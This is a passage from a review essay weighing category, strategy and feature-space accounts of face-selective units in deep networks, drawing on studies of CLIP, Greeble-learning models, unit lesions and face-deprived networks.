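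Supporters of the category account can accept that a network can set aside kernels for cars, since it might do the same for any category different enough from the rest. But this result weakens one argument for their view, because a separate set of kernels for faces is no longer evidence that faces have a special status.

Recognizing cars is also more like recognizing faces than recognizing food is. Dishes share no fixed layout, so sorting them doesn't require anything like second-order spacing. Different car models do share a basic arrangement of parts, but a model includes thousands of near-identical cars, whereas a person's face is usually unique.

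The controls therefore test whether faces are the only category that a network separates, but they don't distinguish the effect of category from that of level of discrimination. That would require a network that only has to detect faces but has to identify individuals of some other category. If the kernels that matter most for telling individuals apart then served the other category, that would support the strategy account. Later experiments on fine discrimination among cars and birds come closer to this comparison.

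### Driving and suppressing face-selective units

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tests the functional claim on units that a localizer selected. The model, Topo-Omni, processes video, sound and text. To build it, the researchers gave the units of an existing model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, positions on a flat sheet and trained the model further so that neighbouring units would respond similarly. Face-selective units formed clusters on the sheet. A version without the spatial training had about as many selective units, and they were about as selective, but they were scattered.

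The researchers did not set the units to zero. They calculated how the units' average response to one category differed from their average response to all the others, and then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed an image. For a category *c*, the change is

new response = a(x) + λv<sub>c</sub>

where a(x) is the units' normal response to image x, v<sub>c</sub> is the average response to category *c* minus the average response to the other categories, and λ sets the direction and size of the change. A positive λ drives the units toward the category and a negative λ suppresses it.

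Suppose a face-selective unit's average response is 8 to faces and 3 to everything else (these numbers are invented), so v is 5. With λ = 1, a house that would normally produce a response of 3 produces 8, the average for faces. With λ = −1, a face that would normally produce 8 produces 3, the average for other images.

When the researchers drove 15% of the face-selective units in this way, the model reported a face for nearly every image, whatever it showed. Driving the body, scene and object units also biased the model's answers toward those categories, but much more weakly. The effect may have been strongest for faces because the face units were the most selective of the four groups. Their d′ was 0.36, compared with 0.21 for bodies and scenes and 0.14 for objects, so the added difference may have been a clearer signal.

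Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units reduced face identification almost to zero but left accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing body-, scene- or object-selective units reduced face identification only modestly. The researchers conclude that the face-selective units are necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces at the category level.

The body-selective cluster responded to faces about as strongly as to bodies, yet the model could still identify faces when the researchers suppressed body-selective units. A strong response to faces therefore didn't guarantee that the units were necessary for identifying faces. This evidence is imperfect, because the researchers subtracted the difference between bodies and everything else, including faces. That may have left the cluster's information about faces in place.

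That the units are "necessary" is a strong claim to base on this kind of suppression. Setting a unit to zero removes its information, but subtracting the face difference can make the unit respond as if no face were present. Later layers then receive misleading evidence, which could override correct evidence from the unaltered units. A model might therefore perform well without its face-selective units but fail when those units indicate the wrong answer.

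The comparison between clusters also changes both the units and the direction in which they are altered. Suppressing the face cluster alters the face units in the face direction, and suppressing the scene cluster alters the scene units in the scene direction. Subtracting the face difference from an equal number of randomly chosen units would show how much of the effect depends on the face-selective units.

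"Face identification" in this experiment appears to mean recognising that an image shows a face, not whose face it is. The network therefore discriminates all four categories at the same level, which avoids the main confound in the 2022 two-task network. But the experiment doesn't test whether the units help to tell people apart, so it can't rule out the strategy account for that task. The feature-space account also predicts the result if the added or subtracted signal represents visual features that mostly occur in faces.

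### Units that respond to photographs, drawings and text

The best evidence for the semantic claim comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. One part of CLIP turns images into lists of numbers, and another part does the same for text. Training makes the lists similar for an image and its own caption, and different for mismatched images and captions. A photograph of something, a cartoon of it and a picture of its written name may all appear with similar captions, so training favors similar lists for all three images.

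Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined individual units in this image part. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes their two methods. They searched a collection of images for those that produced the strongest response in a unit. They also started with an image and adjusted its pixels step by step to increase the response, which shows what the unit responds to most strongly without relying on existing pictures.

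Their best-known example is a unit that responds to photographs of a person in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character, spiders, and an image of the word "spider", which the network receives as pixels. A photograph of a costumed man and a row of printed letters share almost no shapes or textures, so one simple visual feature can't explain the unit's response to both.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a unit in Inception v1, an older image network, that responds to photographs of people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces. A localizer of photographs could label such a unit face-selective even though it doesn't track the category across picture styles. Varying the style is therefore a useful way to test whether a unit labeled face-selective tracks the category.

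Human brains contain cells with a similar range of responses. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from electrodes in people with epilepsy and found a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Such neurons are in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, and not in the FFA. Their resemblance to CLIP's units therefore provides little evidence about whether the FFA responds to faces in every form.

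CLIP's units often respond to something better described as a theme than a category. One unit responds to both spiders and a man in a Spider-Man costume, which people associate with the same character but wouldn't ordinarily put in the same category. Another responds to the television series *Friends* and to Jennifer Aniston, who starred in it. Captions probably encourage such associations because they mention related people and things together. These units are still evidence that a unit can respond to meaning across different depictions.

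Some concepts that CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own. OpenAI found that the model could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but found no San Francisco unit. The researchers suspect that the information lies in a pattern across many units. If so, examining units one at a time would miss some of what the network represents about a category.

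The functional evidence in CLIP is weaker. A unit that responds to finance is active for piggy banks and for the text "$$$". OpenAI showed that activating this unit with written text could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. This suggests that the unit contributes to the classification, but text in an image also changes the responses of many other units. Removing a single unit may not show whether it contributes, because many units in CLIP represent overlapping concepts and can compensate for one another.

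### How language training changes selectivity

CLIP differs from ordinary image networks in its training images as well as its captions, so its units alone can't show what language contributes. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, ran a more controlled comparison. They took a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, already trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs, and trained a copy further on the same photographs with an additional language task.

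For each photograph, an image-captioning model wrote a caption, and a language model converted the caption into 768 numbers representing its meaning. The copy had to predict these numbers from the photograph while continuing to name the object. It named objects almost as accurately as the original, at 76.12% compared with 76.13%.

Lu and Wang used fLoc images of faces, bodies, places and words, along with scrambled images. They used half of the images to select units and the other half to measure those units' selectivity. The table gives the percentage of selective units in one late layer.

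| Preferred category | Original network | After language training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

The number of face-selective units rose about 3.5-fold and the number of word-selective units about fivefold. But their average selectivity fell, especially in later layers. Lu and Wang measured selectivity with an index of the same form as the FSI. The selective units also became more evenly distributed across image positions in the later layers. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP showed all three differences from the original network.

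Lu and Wang interpret this as a shift from narrow visual features toward broader, more semantic representations. Language training may instead have added many weakly selective units without changing the strongly selective ones. Suppose 2% of units are selective at first, with an average index of 0.5, and another 5% then pass the threshold with an average index of 0.2. The average across all selective units falls to about 0.29, even though the original units have not changed.

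The selection rule makes this possible. Lu and Wang required a unit to respond more to its preferred category than to each of the others, in separate t-tests at p < 0.05. With 72 images per category, a unit can pass one of these tests with a d′ of roughly 0.3. At a similarly lenient threshold, Dipani and Ratan Murty found selectivity in untrained networks, but it did not hold consistently on new images. Since the language-trained network began as a copy of the original, researchers could follow the same units through training and see whether each unit's selectivity fell.

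The original network is also an incomplete control. It didn't receive an equivalent period of further training without captions, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself. CLIP makes a language effect more plausible, but it was trained on different images with a different objective.

The localizer contained photographs and words but no face drawings or people's names, so the larger number of face-selective units doesn't show that these units respond to faces however they are depicted. The scrambled images help rule out a preference for simple properties such as contrast and texture, but not for the shapes of eyes or the outline of a head. Lu and Wang did not lesion the units, so it is unknown whether the additional face-selective units contribute to face recognition.

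## The view that selective units track how similar items are told apart

Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has built the most developed models supporting the strategy account. In *Why is the Fusiform Face Area Recruited for Other Domains of Expertise?* (2018), he argues that faces are special only because people need to tell them apart. If he is right, units that respond to faces would be just as useful for telling apart cups or typefaces, given a reason to do so.

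The strategy account has two versions. In the fine-discrimination version, selective units help with any task that involves telling similar items apart, whatever information the task requires. A unit that separates two species of mushroom by colour would fit only this version. In the arrangement version, selective units help the network use configural information, which is information about how parts are arranged. An example that would fit only this version is a unit that separates a triangle of dots from a row of dots.

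Yovel and Kanwisher found that the FFA responds no more strongly in spacing tasks than in part tasks. This counts against the arrangement version, at least in the brain, but is compatible with the fine-discrimination version, because both tasks required people to tell similar faces apart.

### A race to learn Greebles

The expertise hypothesis in humans leaves open why the FFA, if it starts out processing faces, would come to process cars or Greebles when neighbouring regions already recognise other objects. To explain this, Tong, Joyce and Cottrell (2008) assumed that regions of cortex compete for each new task and that the region that learns it fastest takes it over. They trained one network to model the FFA and another to model a general object region, then measured which learned Greebles sooner.

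*Solving the Visual Expertise Mystery* (Joyce and Cottrell, 2003) describes an earlier version of the experiment. It used 300 small greyscale images of faces, books, cans, cups and Greebles, with 12 individuals in each category and five images of each individual. Fixed filters picked out edges of different sizes and angles, and statistical compression reduced the filter outputs to 40 numbers. These numbers fed a hidden layer of 60 units, which sat between the input and the final scores. Training adjusted only the weights into and out of the hidden layer.

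In the first phase, every network learned to sort images into faces, books, cans and cups. "Expert" networks also learned to name ten individuals from one of these categories, such as ten faces. In the second phase, all the networks learned to name ten Greebles while continuing with their original tasks. Joyce and Cottrell copied each network at intervals during the first phase and trained every copy on Greebles to measure how the amount of earlier training affected Greeble learning.

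The networks that had only sorted images into kinds took the longest to learn Greebles, and extra practice at sorting didn't help them. The expert networks learned faster, and extra practice at naming individuals made them faster still. This was true for experts in faces, cans, cups and books, although extra practice helped the face experts most.

According to Cottrell, the networks mastered their first task in fewer than 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, but training well beyond that point kept reducing the time they needed for Greebles. He points out that overtraining on one task usually makes it harder for a network to transfer to another.

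### Why naming individuals helps

Suppose that each image reaches the hidden layer as two numbers. The first differs greatly between kinds of object, and the second differs slightly between individuals of the same kind. A hidden unit multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. (Real hidden units also squash this sum into a limited range, which the example leaves out.) The table shows the response of one such unit after each type of training. **All numbers are invented.**

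| Image | First number | Second number | Unit trained on kinds (weights 2 and 0.5) | Unit trained on individual faces (weights 0.5 and 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.1 | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 1 | −0.1 | 1.95 | −0.5 |
| Cup 1 | −1 | 0.1 | −1.95 | 0.5 |
| Cup 2 | −1 | −0.1 | −2.05 | −1.5 |
| Greeble 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Greeble 2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1 |

When the network is trained to name kinds, it must answer "face" for both Anna and Ben. The first number reliably predicts that answer, so its weight grows. The second number only separates Anna from Ben, who should get the same answer, so its weight stays small. Anna and Ben start 0.2 apart and end up 0.1 apart, while the faces end up about 4 from the cups.

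A network trained to name people must give different answers for Anna and Ben, who differ only in the second number. Training therefore increases that number's weight until the original difference of 0.2 becomes 2. Cottrell calls this the "spreading transform". The same weights apply to every image, so the two cups also move apart, although this network never had to distinguish them.

Neither network has trained on Greebles yet, but the two Greebles are already 2 apart in the network trained on individuals and only 0.1 apart in the other. To name them, a network has to learn an output weight, *v*, that turns the gap between them, *g*, into a difference in score. Suppose the score difference should be 1. Standard training changes *v* in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the gap, so each step changes the score difference in proportion to

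(1 − vg) × g²

If *v* starts at 0, the first step is proportional to g², which is 4 in the network trained on individuals and 0.01 in the network trained on kinds. The first network therefore starts learning 400 times faster.

The actual advantage was much smaller. In Joyce and Cottrell's plot of learning times, all the averages lie between 650 and 1,200 epochs, less than a twofold difference. The hidden weights also change during the second phase, so a network trained on kinds can learn to spread the Greebles apart.

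The head start depends on the Greebles differing in a feature that the earlier task had already amplified. If they differed only in a third number that was the same for every face, training on faces wouldn't help. Cottrell says that cups and Greebles do share features in this sense. This brings his model close to the feature-space account. A network may learn certain general features because it has to tell individuals apart, and its units may be responding to those features.

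### Tests of the explanation

Joyce and Cottrell measured how much the hidden units' responses varied across Greebles before the networks had trained on any. Expert networks whose responses varied more learned Greebles faster. Across all the networks they plotted, the correlation between variation and learning time was −0.83, although part of this probably reflects the overall difference between experts and non-experts.

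Cottrell's group originally expected expert training to keep hidden units in the middle of their range, where weights change most easily. But Joyce and Cottrell found that networks with less adjustable units learned Greebles faster. They then looked at how the units' responses varied and arrived at the spreading explanation instead.

The original comparison between expert and non-expert networks was not entirely fair. In the first phase, an expert network had 14 possible answers and a non-expert network had four, and the expert network's task was harder. Learning more distinctions, or harder ones, might alone have produced the expert network's advantage.

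Tran, Joyce and Cottrell (2004), in *Visual Expertise Depends on How You Slice the Space*, matched the number of answers by using six letters in six fonts. Some networks learned to name the letter and others learned to name the font, using the same images. A letter network must group the As from all six fonts together, while a font network must tell them apart. The font networks learned Greebles faster at every stage of training. Letters look nothing like faces, so a resemblance to faces can't explain the font networks' advantage. But fonts were still harder to learn than letters. The researchers first tried 15 fonts, which the networks never learned satisfactorily, and then kept the six that were easiest to tell apart.

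In *Are Greebles Special?*, Tong, Joyce and Cottrell (2005) matched the tasks for difficulty as well as number of answers. One group of networks learned to sort ten kinds of object, and another learned to name ten people. Both groups then had to name ten individual lamps, ships or swords, and the networks trained on people were faster. But the groups had trained on different images, so faces may have been better training material. Tran and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by training all their networks on the same material. Together, the two experiments make it fairly likely that the level of discrimination matters in its own right.

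Tong and colleagues also reversed the original training order. Networks that had learned to name individual cups later learned faces faster than networks that had only sorted objects. The fine-discrimination version predicts this because it does not treat faces as special in that order.

These models are very simple, and their tasks are much easier than recognising people in everyday life. The five images of each cup or can were copies of one picture, shifted by a pixel or rotated by up to 3 degrees. The face images varied in expression, but none of the networks had to recognise someone from the side or in different light. Cottrell and a co-author also found that the original version of the model could not reproduce the results of an experiment in which people learned either kinds or finer distinctions.

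Brain imaging provides some support for this view. In *Beyond Shape*, Wong, Palmeri and colleagues (2009) found that activity in part of the right fusiform gyrus increased after people learned to tell individual invented objects apart.

### Sharing units between faces and objects

People who are good at recognizing faces don't seem to have less capacity for recognizing objects such as cars. Wang, Gauthier and Cottrell (2016), in *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?*, used Cottrell's model to examine why, since faces and objects might compete for capacity in a network that uses the same units for both. Gauthier and colleagues had earlier tested 256 people on their memory for faces and for eight other categories. Scores for faces and objects shared almost none of their variance among people with the least experience of those categories, but 59% among those with the most.

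Wang and colleagues built one network for each person and used the person's face-memory score to set its number of hidden units:

hidden units = 34 × face score − 14, rounded down

Each person's score determined the number of hidden units in the network, from two for the lowest score, 0.47, to 20 for a perfect score of 1. The person's reported experience determined how many different training pictures the network received for each item, from four to 12. Each network learned to name ten people, then also learned ten species of butterfly, ten models of car and ten species of leaf. As experience increased, the variance shared between faces and objects rose from almost zero to 61%, close to the human result.

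The design makes this match less surprising. The number of hidden units limits a network's performance on both faces and objects. With few training pictures, every network does badly on objects, whatever its size. With more pictures, larger networks do better on objects too, and the face and object scores become correlated.

A more informative result is that learning objects well did not make a network worse at recognising faces. Wang and colleagues compared two networks with 50 hidden units each, one with three training pictures per item and the other with 12. Both recognised 87.5% of faces, but the network with less varied experience recognised only 17% of objects, while the other recognised 83%. The objects were also spread across the hidden layer before the networks had trained on them, as the Greebles had been.

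In a further experiment, the networks still named individual people but only had to sort the objects into butterflies, cars and leaves. The shared variance rose only from 32% to 41% with experience, compared with 5% to 83% when the networks had to tell the objects apart more finely. Wang and colleagues explain that sorting was so easy that nearly every network did well. Such uniformly high scores can't show much relationship with another ability, so this result doesn't establish that sorting depends on different units.

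Dobs and colleagues found separate face and object kernels, but their network only had to sort objects into kinds, so their finding need not conflict with these results. Under the fine-discrimination version of this view, a network that identifies individuals in both categories should separate the two categories less. Wang and colleagues did not lesion the hidden units to test this.

### Fine discrimination without much use of arrangement

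Telling similar items apart doesn't necessarily require attention to how their parts are arranged. In a conference abstract, *A computational study of subordinate-level processing in faces and objects*, Weng and Dahl (2025) report training networks to make fine distinctions among human faces, monkey faces, cartoon faces or objects. They then altered the images to separate the use of parts from the use of arrangement. Networks trained on objects relied very little on arrangement, and Weng and Dahl conclude that these networks processed items differently from those trained on faces.

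The abstract gives no accuracies, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was. If the difference holds up, training a network to identify individuals isn't enough to make it use a face-like strategy. Evidence for the fine-discrimination version would then have little bearing on the arrangement version.

Learning to make fine distinctions can still have other effects usually associated with faces. In *Visual Expertise Explains Image Inversion Effects*, Gahl, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) modelled the human retina and its connections to the brain, and found that this learning changed how well the model handled upside-down images.

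### Letters and their arrangement

Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024) suggest that a network comes to rely on arrangement because arrangement is more dependable when viewing conditions change. They tested this in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, a preprint that *Communications Biology* published in 2025, using patterns of four handwritten letters placed in a grid of 25 squares. Each task had 24 patterns, which differed as follows.

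| Task | Letters | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Different in each pattern | Same in every pattern |
| Configural | L, R, N and M in every pattern | Different in each pattern |
| Combined | Different in each pattern | Different in each pattern |

A network had to match one pattern, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees or shrunk to as little as 40% of its original size, to one of four options. The test patterns were not in its training data, and chance accuracy was 25%.

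The networks learned both the local and the configural task. At first, networks trained on the local task could partly solve the configural one, because a pattern with a different letter also has a different letter in a particular place. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the letter positions in the local task, networks could still learn the task they were trained on but did poorly on the other.

The researchers then replaced the letters with new ones. Accuracy on the local task fell but stayed above chance, while accuracy on the configural task did not change. For the configural task, the networks had learned to use positions regardless of which letters filled them, which is the kind of general mechanism the arrangement version requires.

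Jang and colleagues trained the networks on the combined task, then tested them on each cue alone to see which one they preferred. The networks were much more accurate when only the arrangement differed. Networks with feedback connections, which let later processing affect earlier processing, showed about the same preference as feedforward ones. A vision transformer, a type of network that can directly compare distant parts of an image, showed a stronger preference than a convolutional network.

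The stimuli may have favoured arrangement over parts. At 40% of its original size, each letter occupies only 8 × 8 pixels, which makes it hard to read but leaves its position fairly clear. The handwriting also varied between images, while the relative positions of the letters stayed the same. The networks may have learned to use arrangement because it was the more reliable cue. If so, a different set of training images could lead a network to rely more on parts than on arrangement.

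Faces also share a first-order arrangement and differ in second-order spacing, whereas the letter patterns in the configural task have completely different layouts, so a network could distinguish them without being sensitive to small changes in distance. Human face recognition gets much worse when faces are turned upside down, so robustness to rotation can't explain why people process faces as they do. Robustness to changes in size is a more plausible benefit of processing them this way.

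### From letters to faces

Jang and colleagues next trained networks to identify up to 350 people from photographs, which they also rotated and scaled. They tested these networks on a small number of computer-generated faces. In one set, the faces differed in features such as the size of the eyes and mouth. In the other, the eyes, nose and mouth had the same shapes but different positions. The networks recognised faces in the second set better, so this result does involve something like second-order spacing.

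Larger pixel changes probably don't explain the advantage, because networks trained to name ImageNet objects didn't show it on the same faces. But enlarging an eye also changes the distances around it, which is the problem Zhu and colleagues identified in the human experiments.

The comparison with ImageNet has the same confound as Dobs and colleagues' two-task network. The networks trained on people learned to identify individuals, while the others mostly learned to name kinds of things, so the preference for arrangement could come from experience with faces or from having to tell similar items apart.

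A network can also be very good at recognising photographs of faces without using their geometry. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, tested networks on recognising faces from geometry alone. Networks trained on face photographs had almost no success, but networks trained only on faces without texture readily generalised to faces with texture.

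*Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments* (Strehle and Tong, 2025) reports that a face-trained network does rely on shape in a human-like way when it compares faces. The two findings may be compatible. Faces without texture look very different from photographs, so a network could fail on them because they are unfamiliar, even if it uses shape in ordinary images.

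Lee and colleagues' result is good evidence that training affects strategy, but it doesn't distinguish the use of facial parts from the use of the spacing between them, because facial geometry includes both the shape of a nose and the distance between the eyes.

### What happens in individual units

Neither Cottrell's group nor Jang and colleagues used a localizer to find face-selective units and then tested them. Lee and colleagues' findings about geometry and texture likewise concern the accuracy of whole networks. The strategy account therefore has much better evidence from whole networks than from the selective units it is meant to explain.

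Cottrell's group provides the closest evidence for the fine-discrimination version of this view. Cottrell compared what two randomly chosen hidden units in a face network responded to before and after Greeble training, and found almost no change. This suggests that units that had learned to tell faces apart could help with Greebles with little further adjustment. But two units are a very small sample, and he did not select them for their response to faces.

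Jang and colleagues measured units throughout a ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 20 combined-task images that produced the strongest response and checked whether these came from the same class. They scored the unit's sensitivity as

S = 1 − H / log₂N

where N is the number of classes, four in this case, and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the 20 images are divided among the classes. If all 20 come from one class, H is 0 and S is 1. With ten images from each of two classes, H is 1 and S is 0.5. With five from each of the four classes, S is 0.

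Units in early layers were more sensitive to the letters, and units in later layers were more sensitive to the arrangement. This fits the arrangement version, but in the combined task each class has its own letters and its own arrangement, so a unit that prefers one class could be responding to either. Separating the two would require images that put one class's letters in another class's arrangement, and the published methods don't describe any.

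Localizers may also be poor at finding the units that matter most for the fine-discrimination version. The spreading transform should make a unit's responses vary widely from face to face, and Cottrell predicts the same for neurons in the FFA. But that variation lowers a unit's score on both d′ and the t-test.

Suppose two units both have an average response of 6 to faces and 2 to other images, with a standard deviation of 1 for the other images. The first responds almost equally to every face, with a standard deviation of 1, while the second responds very differently to different people, with a standard deviation of 4. The second is much more useful for identifying someone, but its d′ is about 1.4, compared with 4 for the first, so a strict d′ threshold could remove it from the list of face-selective units.

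A direct test would use a network that identifies both individual people and individual Greebles. The researcher would find its face-selective units with a lenient localizer, lesion them, and measure how much performance drops on each task. If the lesion impaired identifying people and Greebles about equally but had little effect on sorting images into kinds, this would be strong evidence for the fine-discrimination version. If it impaired only identifying people, the category account would be more likely.

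## The view that selective units track general visual features

Cottrell explains why naming cups helps a network learn Greebles by appealing to features that cups and Greebles share. According to the feature-space account, general features also explain why a unit prefers faces.

### Tuning directions

A feature space describes images by numbers. Each feature is one axis, and an image's values on all the features fix its position, much as latitude and longitude fix a place on a map. A unit weights the features and adds them up, like the hidden units in Cottrell's model:

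r = c·f + c<sub>0</sub> = c<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>0</sub>

Here f is the image's list of feature values, c is the unit's list of weights and c<sub>0</sub> is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space, called the unit's tuning direction. The further an image lies along this direction, the stronger the unit's response. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the same formula for face neurons in monkeys, using features that describe the positions of facial landmarks and the face's texture.

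Suppose there are only two features, each scored from 0 to 1: how round the outline is, and how clearly dark patches sit above a lighter area. The unit's weights are 3 and 4, and its constant is 0. **All numbers are invented.**

| Image | Roundness | Dark patches above a lighter area | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's face | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| Ben's face | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| House | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
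| Chair | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Dinner plate | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Bowling ball with finger holes | 1.0 | 0.8 | 6.2 |

In a localizer with the two faces, the house and the chair, the unit's average response is 6.2 to the faces and 1.25 to the house and chair. Its face selectivity index is 0.66, well above the cut-off of 1/3. But the unit responds as strongly to the bowling ball as it does to the faces on average. Adding the ball and the plate to the localizer lowers the index to 0.36, which is still above the cut-off.

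If the feature-space account is right, researchers should be able to predict a unit's responses to faces from its responses to non-faces. The plate has a roundness of 1 and no dark patches, so the unit's response of 3.0 means that the weight for roundness is 3. The response of 1.0 to the chair then means that the weight for dark patches is 4, because 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.0. With these weights, the formula predicts a response of 6.3 to Anna before anyone has shown the unit a face. This prediction would fail if the unit used a separate code for faces.

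### Learning without category labels

Prince and colleagues tested whether such directions develop when a network's training objective doesn't use categories. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without the labels, using a method called Barlow Twins. The network turns two distorted copies of each photograph into two lists of numbers. Training pushes the correlation, measured across many photographs, towards 1 for numbers at the same position in the two lists and towards 0 for numbers at different positions. The network therefore learns to produce matching lists for two copies of one photograph, without repeating information within a list. As a result, different photographs end up in different parts of the feature space.

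The researchers then ran the fLoc images through the network. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and these preferences held on 400 new colour photographs. They did not hold in an untrained AlexNet, which matches Dipani and Ratan Murty's later results.

This shows that a network doesn't need category labels to develop selective units. But the photographs were not a neutral sample of the visual world, because the people who compiled ImageNet collected them category by category, and more than a hundred of the categories are dog breeds. A network trained to tell these photographs apart therefore has to distinguish many animals' heads.

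### What the network lost without its face units

This network doesn't output category labels, so Prince and colleagues trained a readout to assign its outputs to the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The readout's average accuracy was 61.5%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among its top five. They then set the face-selective units in every layer to zero at the same time and measured how accuracy changed for each category.

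ImageNet has no category called "face", so the experiment couldn't measure a loss of face recognition. The largest losses were for several dog breeds and for objects usually photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Accuracy on the ten most affected categories fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. When the researchers silenced the scene-selective units instead, accuracy on the same ten rose by 2.4 points. They chose the ten categories using one set of images and measured the losses on another, so the selection didn't bias the measurement.

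Categories whose photographs normally activated the face-selective units more strongly tended to lose more accuracy when those units were silenced, with a correlation of −0.61. Silencing random sets of units of the same size produced no such pattern.

Prince and colleagues describe dog breeds as categories that rely heavily on facial features. This fits the feature-space account, since a dog's head, like a human face, has two dark eyes above a nose. The account also fits the finding that silencing word-selective units impaired recognition of insects, which have thin, dark lines but no letters. The researchers offer this explanation tentatively because ImageNet contains little text, so the units may have had few words to respond to.

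However, the dog result fits the other accounts almost as well. Dog breeds share a layout and differ in detail, so a supporter of the strategy account can say that the lesion removed units for telling similar items apart. A supporter of the category account can count dog faces as faces. The seat belt and cradle results are harder to explain on the strategy account, because naming a seat belt doesn't require telling similar faces apart. The units were probably responding to the person in the picture, whose presence helps predict the label.

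A more decisive comparison would use categories that resemble one another but not faces, such as species of mushroom. Under the strategy account, silencing the face units should also make these categories harder to tell apart, whereas under the feature-space account it should do so only if mushrooms activate the units.

### Networks deprived of faces

If a unit's preference for faces comes from general features, it should appear even in a network trained without faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet this way and compared it with a standard AlexNet. They used face-detection software and two human raters to find and remove every ImageNet picture containing a human, primate or cartoon face, then removed any category left too small. This left 662,619 of the original 1.28 million training images, in 736 categories.

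The researchers looked for kernels in the fifth convolutional layer that responded more, on average, to faces than to any of 204 other categories. They found two in the deprived network and four in the standard one. They measured how much each kernel preferred faces by dividing its response to faces by its response to the next-best category. This ratio averaged 1.29 in the deprived network and 3.63 in the standard one.

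The layer has 256 kernels and the test had 205 categories, so if each kernel's favourite category were random, one or two would favour faces. The first deprived network had two such kernels, and five more had one or two each. Xu and colleagues interpret these kernels as a face module that emerged without experience of faces, but these numbers are also what one would expect if faces were just another category. The counts arguably fit the feature-space account better than the module account.

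The deprived network was still good at telling faces apart. When the researchers trained a classifier on the outputs of the whole layer to identify 133 people, it was right 69.3% of the time with the deprived network and 65.9% with the standard one. The deprived network was worse at recognising that a picture showed a face at all, with an accuracy of 86.5% compared with 93.9% for the standard network. Xu and colleagues suggest that experience with faces packs them closer together in the feature space, which makes them easier to separate from objects and harder to separate from each other. The accuracy scores come from the whole layer, so they don't show what the two selective kernels contributed.

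The deprived network also trained on about half as many pictures as the standard one. Removing the same number of pictures at random from the standard network's training set would show how much of the difference comes from the lack of faces.

### From objects to faces

In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on objects and retrained only the last layer to sort pictures into faces and objects. All five networks reached at least 97% accuracy on new pictures.

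The researchers then tested the networks on pictures of objects that look like faces. The networks labelled 13% to 20% of these as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. They recognised real faces as faces less often when the pictures were upside down, by 5 to 8 percentage points. Turning objects upside down didn't lower accuracy in most of the networks. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a human-like inversion effect that is specific to faces.

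The inversion result is weaker than it looks. The last layer was trained on ordinary photographs, in which most faces are upright, so it had little training on upside-down faces. Inverted objects were easy to classify correctly because an upside-down chair is still not a face. The test also measures face detection, whereas the classic human inversion effect concerns recognising individuals. Xu and colleagues measured selective kernels directly and found that upright faces produced a stronger response than inverted ones in the standard AlexNet but not in the deprived one. These results suggest that the inversion effect in Zhao and colleagues' networks came largely from training the last layer on faces.

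It is also doubtful that these networks were trained without faces. Zhao and colleagues used pretrained weights from PyTorch, a software library, and treated them as trained without human faces because ImageNet's curators have blurred the faces in its pictures. But Xu and colleagues used PyTorch's pretrained AlexNet as their example of a network trained with faces.

Zhao and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem. They trained the networks from scratch on Caltech-256, a smaller collection of object photographs, after removing the pictures of people. In one version, they also removed the animals, and the networks labelled 24% to 41% of ordinary objects as faces. The rate for face-like objects was only 2 to 11 percentage points higher, and the difference was not significant in two of the five networks.

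Finally, the researchers retrained the last layer to identify 1,000 people. Accuracy averaged 34% for the networks trained on ImageNet and 20% for those trained on Caltech-256. Chance was 0.1%, so features learned from objects contain a lot of information about a person's identity, though far from enough for reliable recognition.

Zhao and colleagues also report "face units", "object units", and a smaller group of units involved in both. They defined a face unit as one whose output correlated with correct face answers, which differs from passing a localizer. These units lie before the retrained layer, so retraining could not have changed their responses. Instead, the last layer learned to use general features that were already there.

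### Between faces and bodies

A unit's tuning direction can point toward more than one category. In *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*, van Dyck and Dobs (2025) looked for units that respond to both faces and bodies. They ran the fLoc images through an AlexNet trained to recognise objects and sorted its units into three groups: face-selective units, which preferred faces to everything else; body-selective units, which preferred bodies to everything else; and "mixed-selective" units, which preferred both faces and bodies to all the remaining categories.

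Face-selective units peaked at about 12% of a layer, and each of the other groups at about 2%. On new photographs, the units kept their preferences but no longer formed three separate clusters, instead lying along a continuum from strong face preference to strong body preference. The groups were therefore partly a product of the cut-offs used to define them, as expected if units can point in any direction in a feature space.

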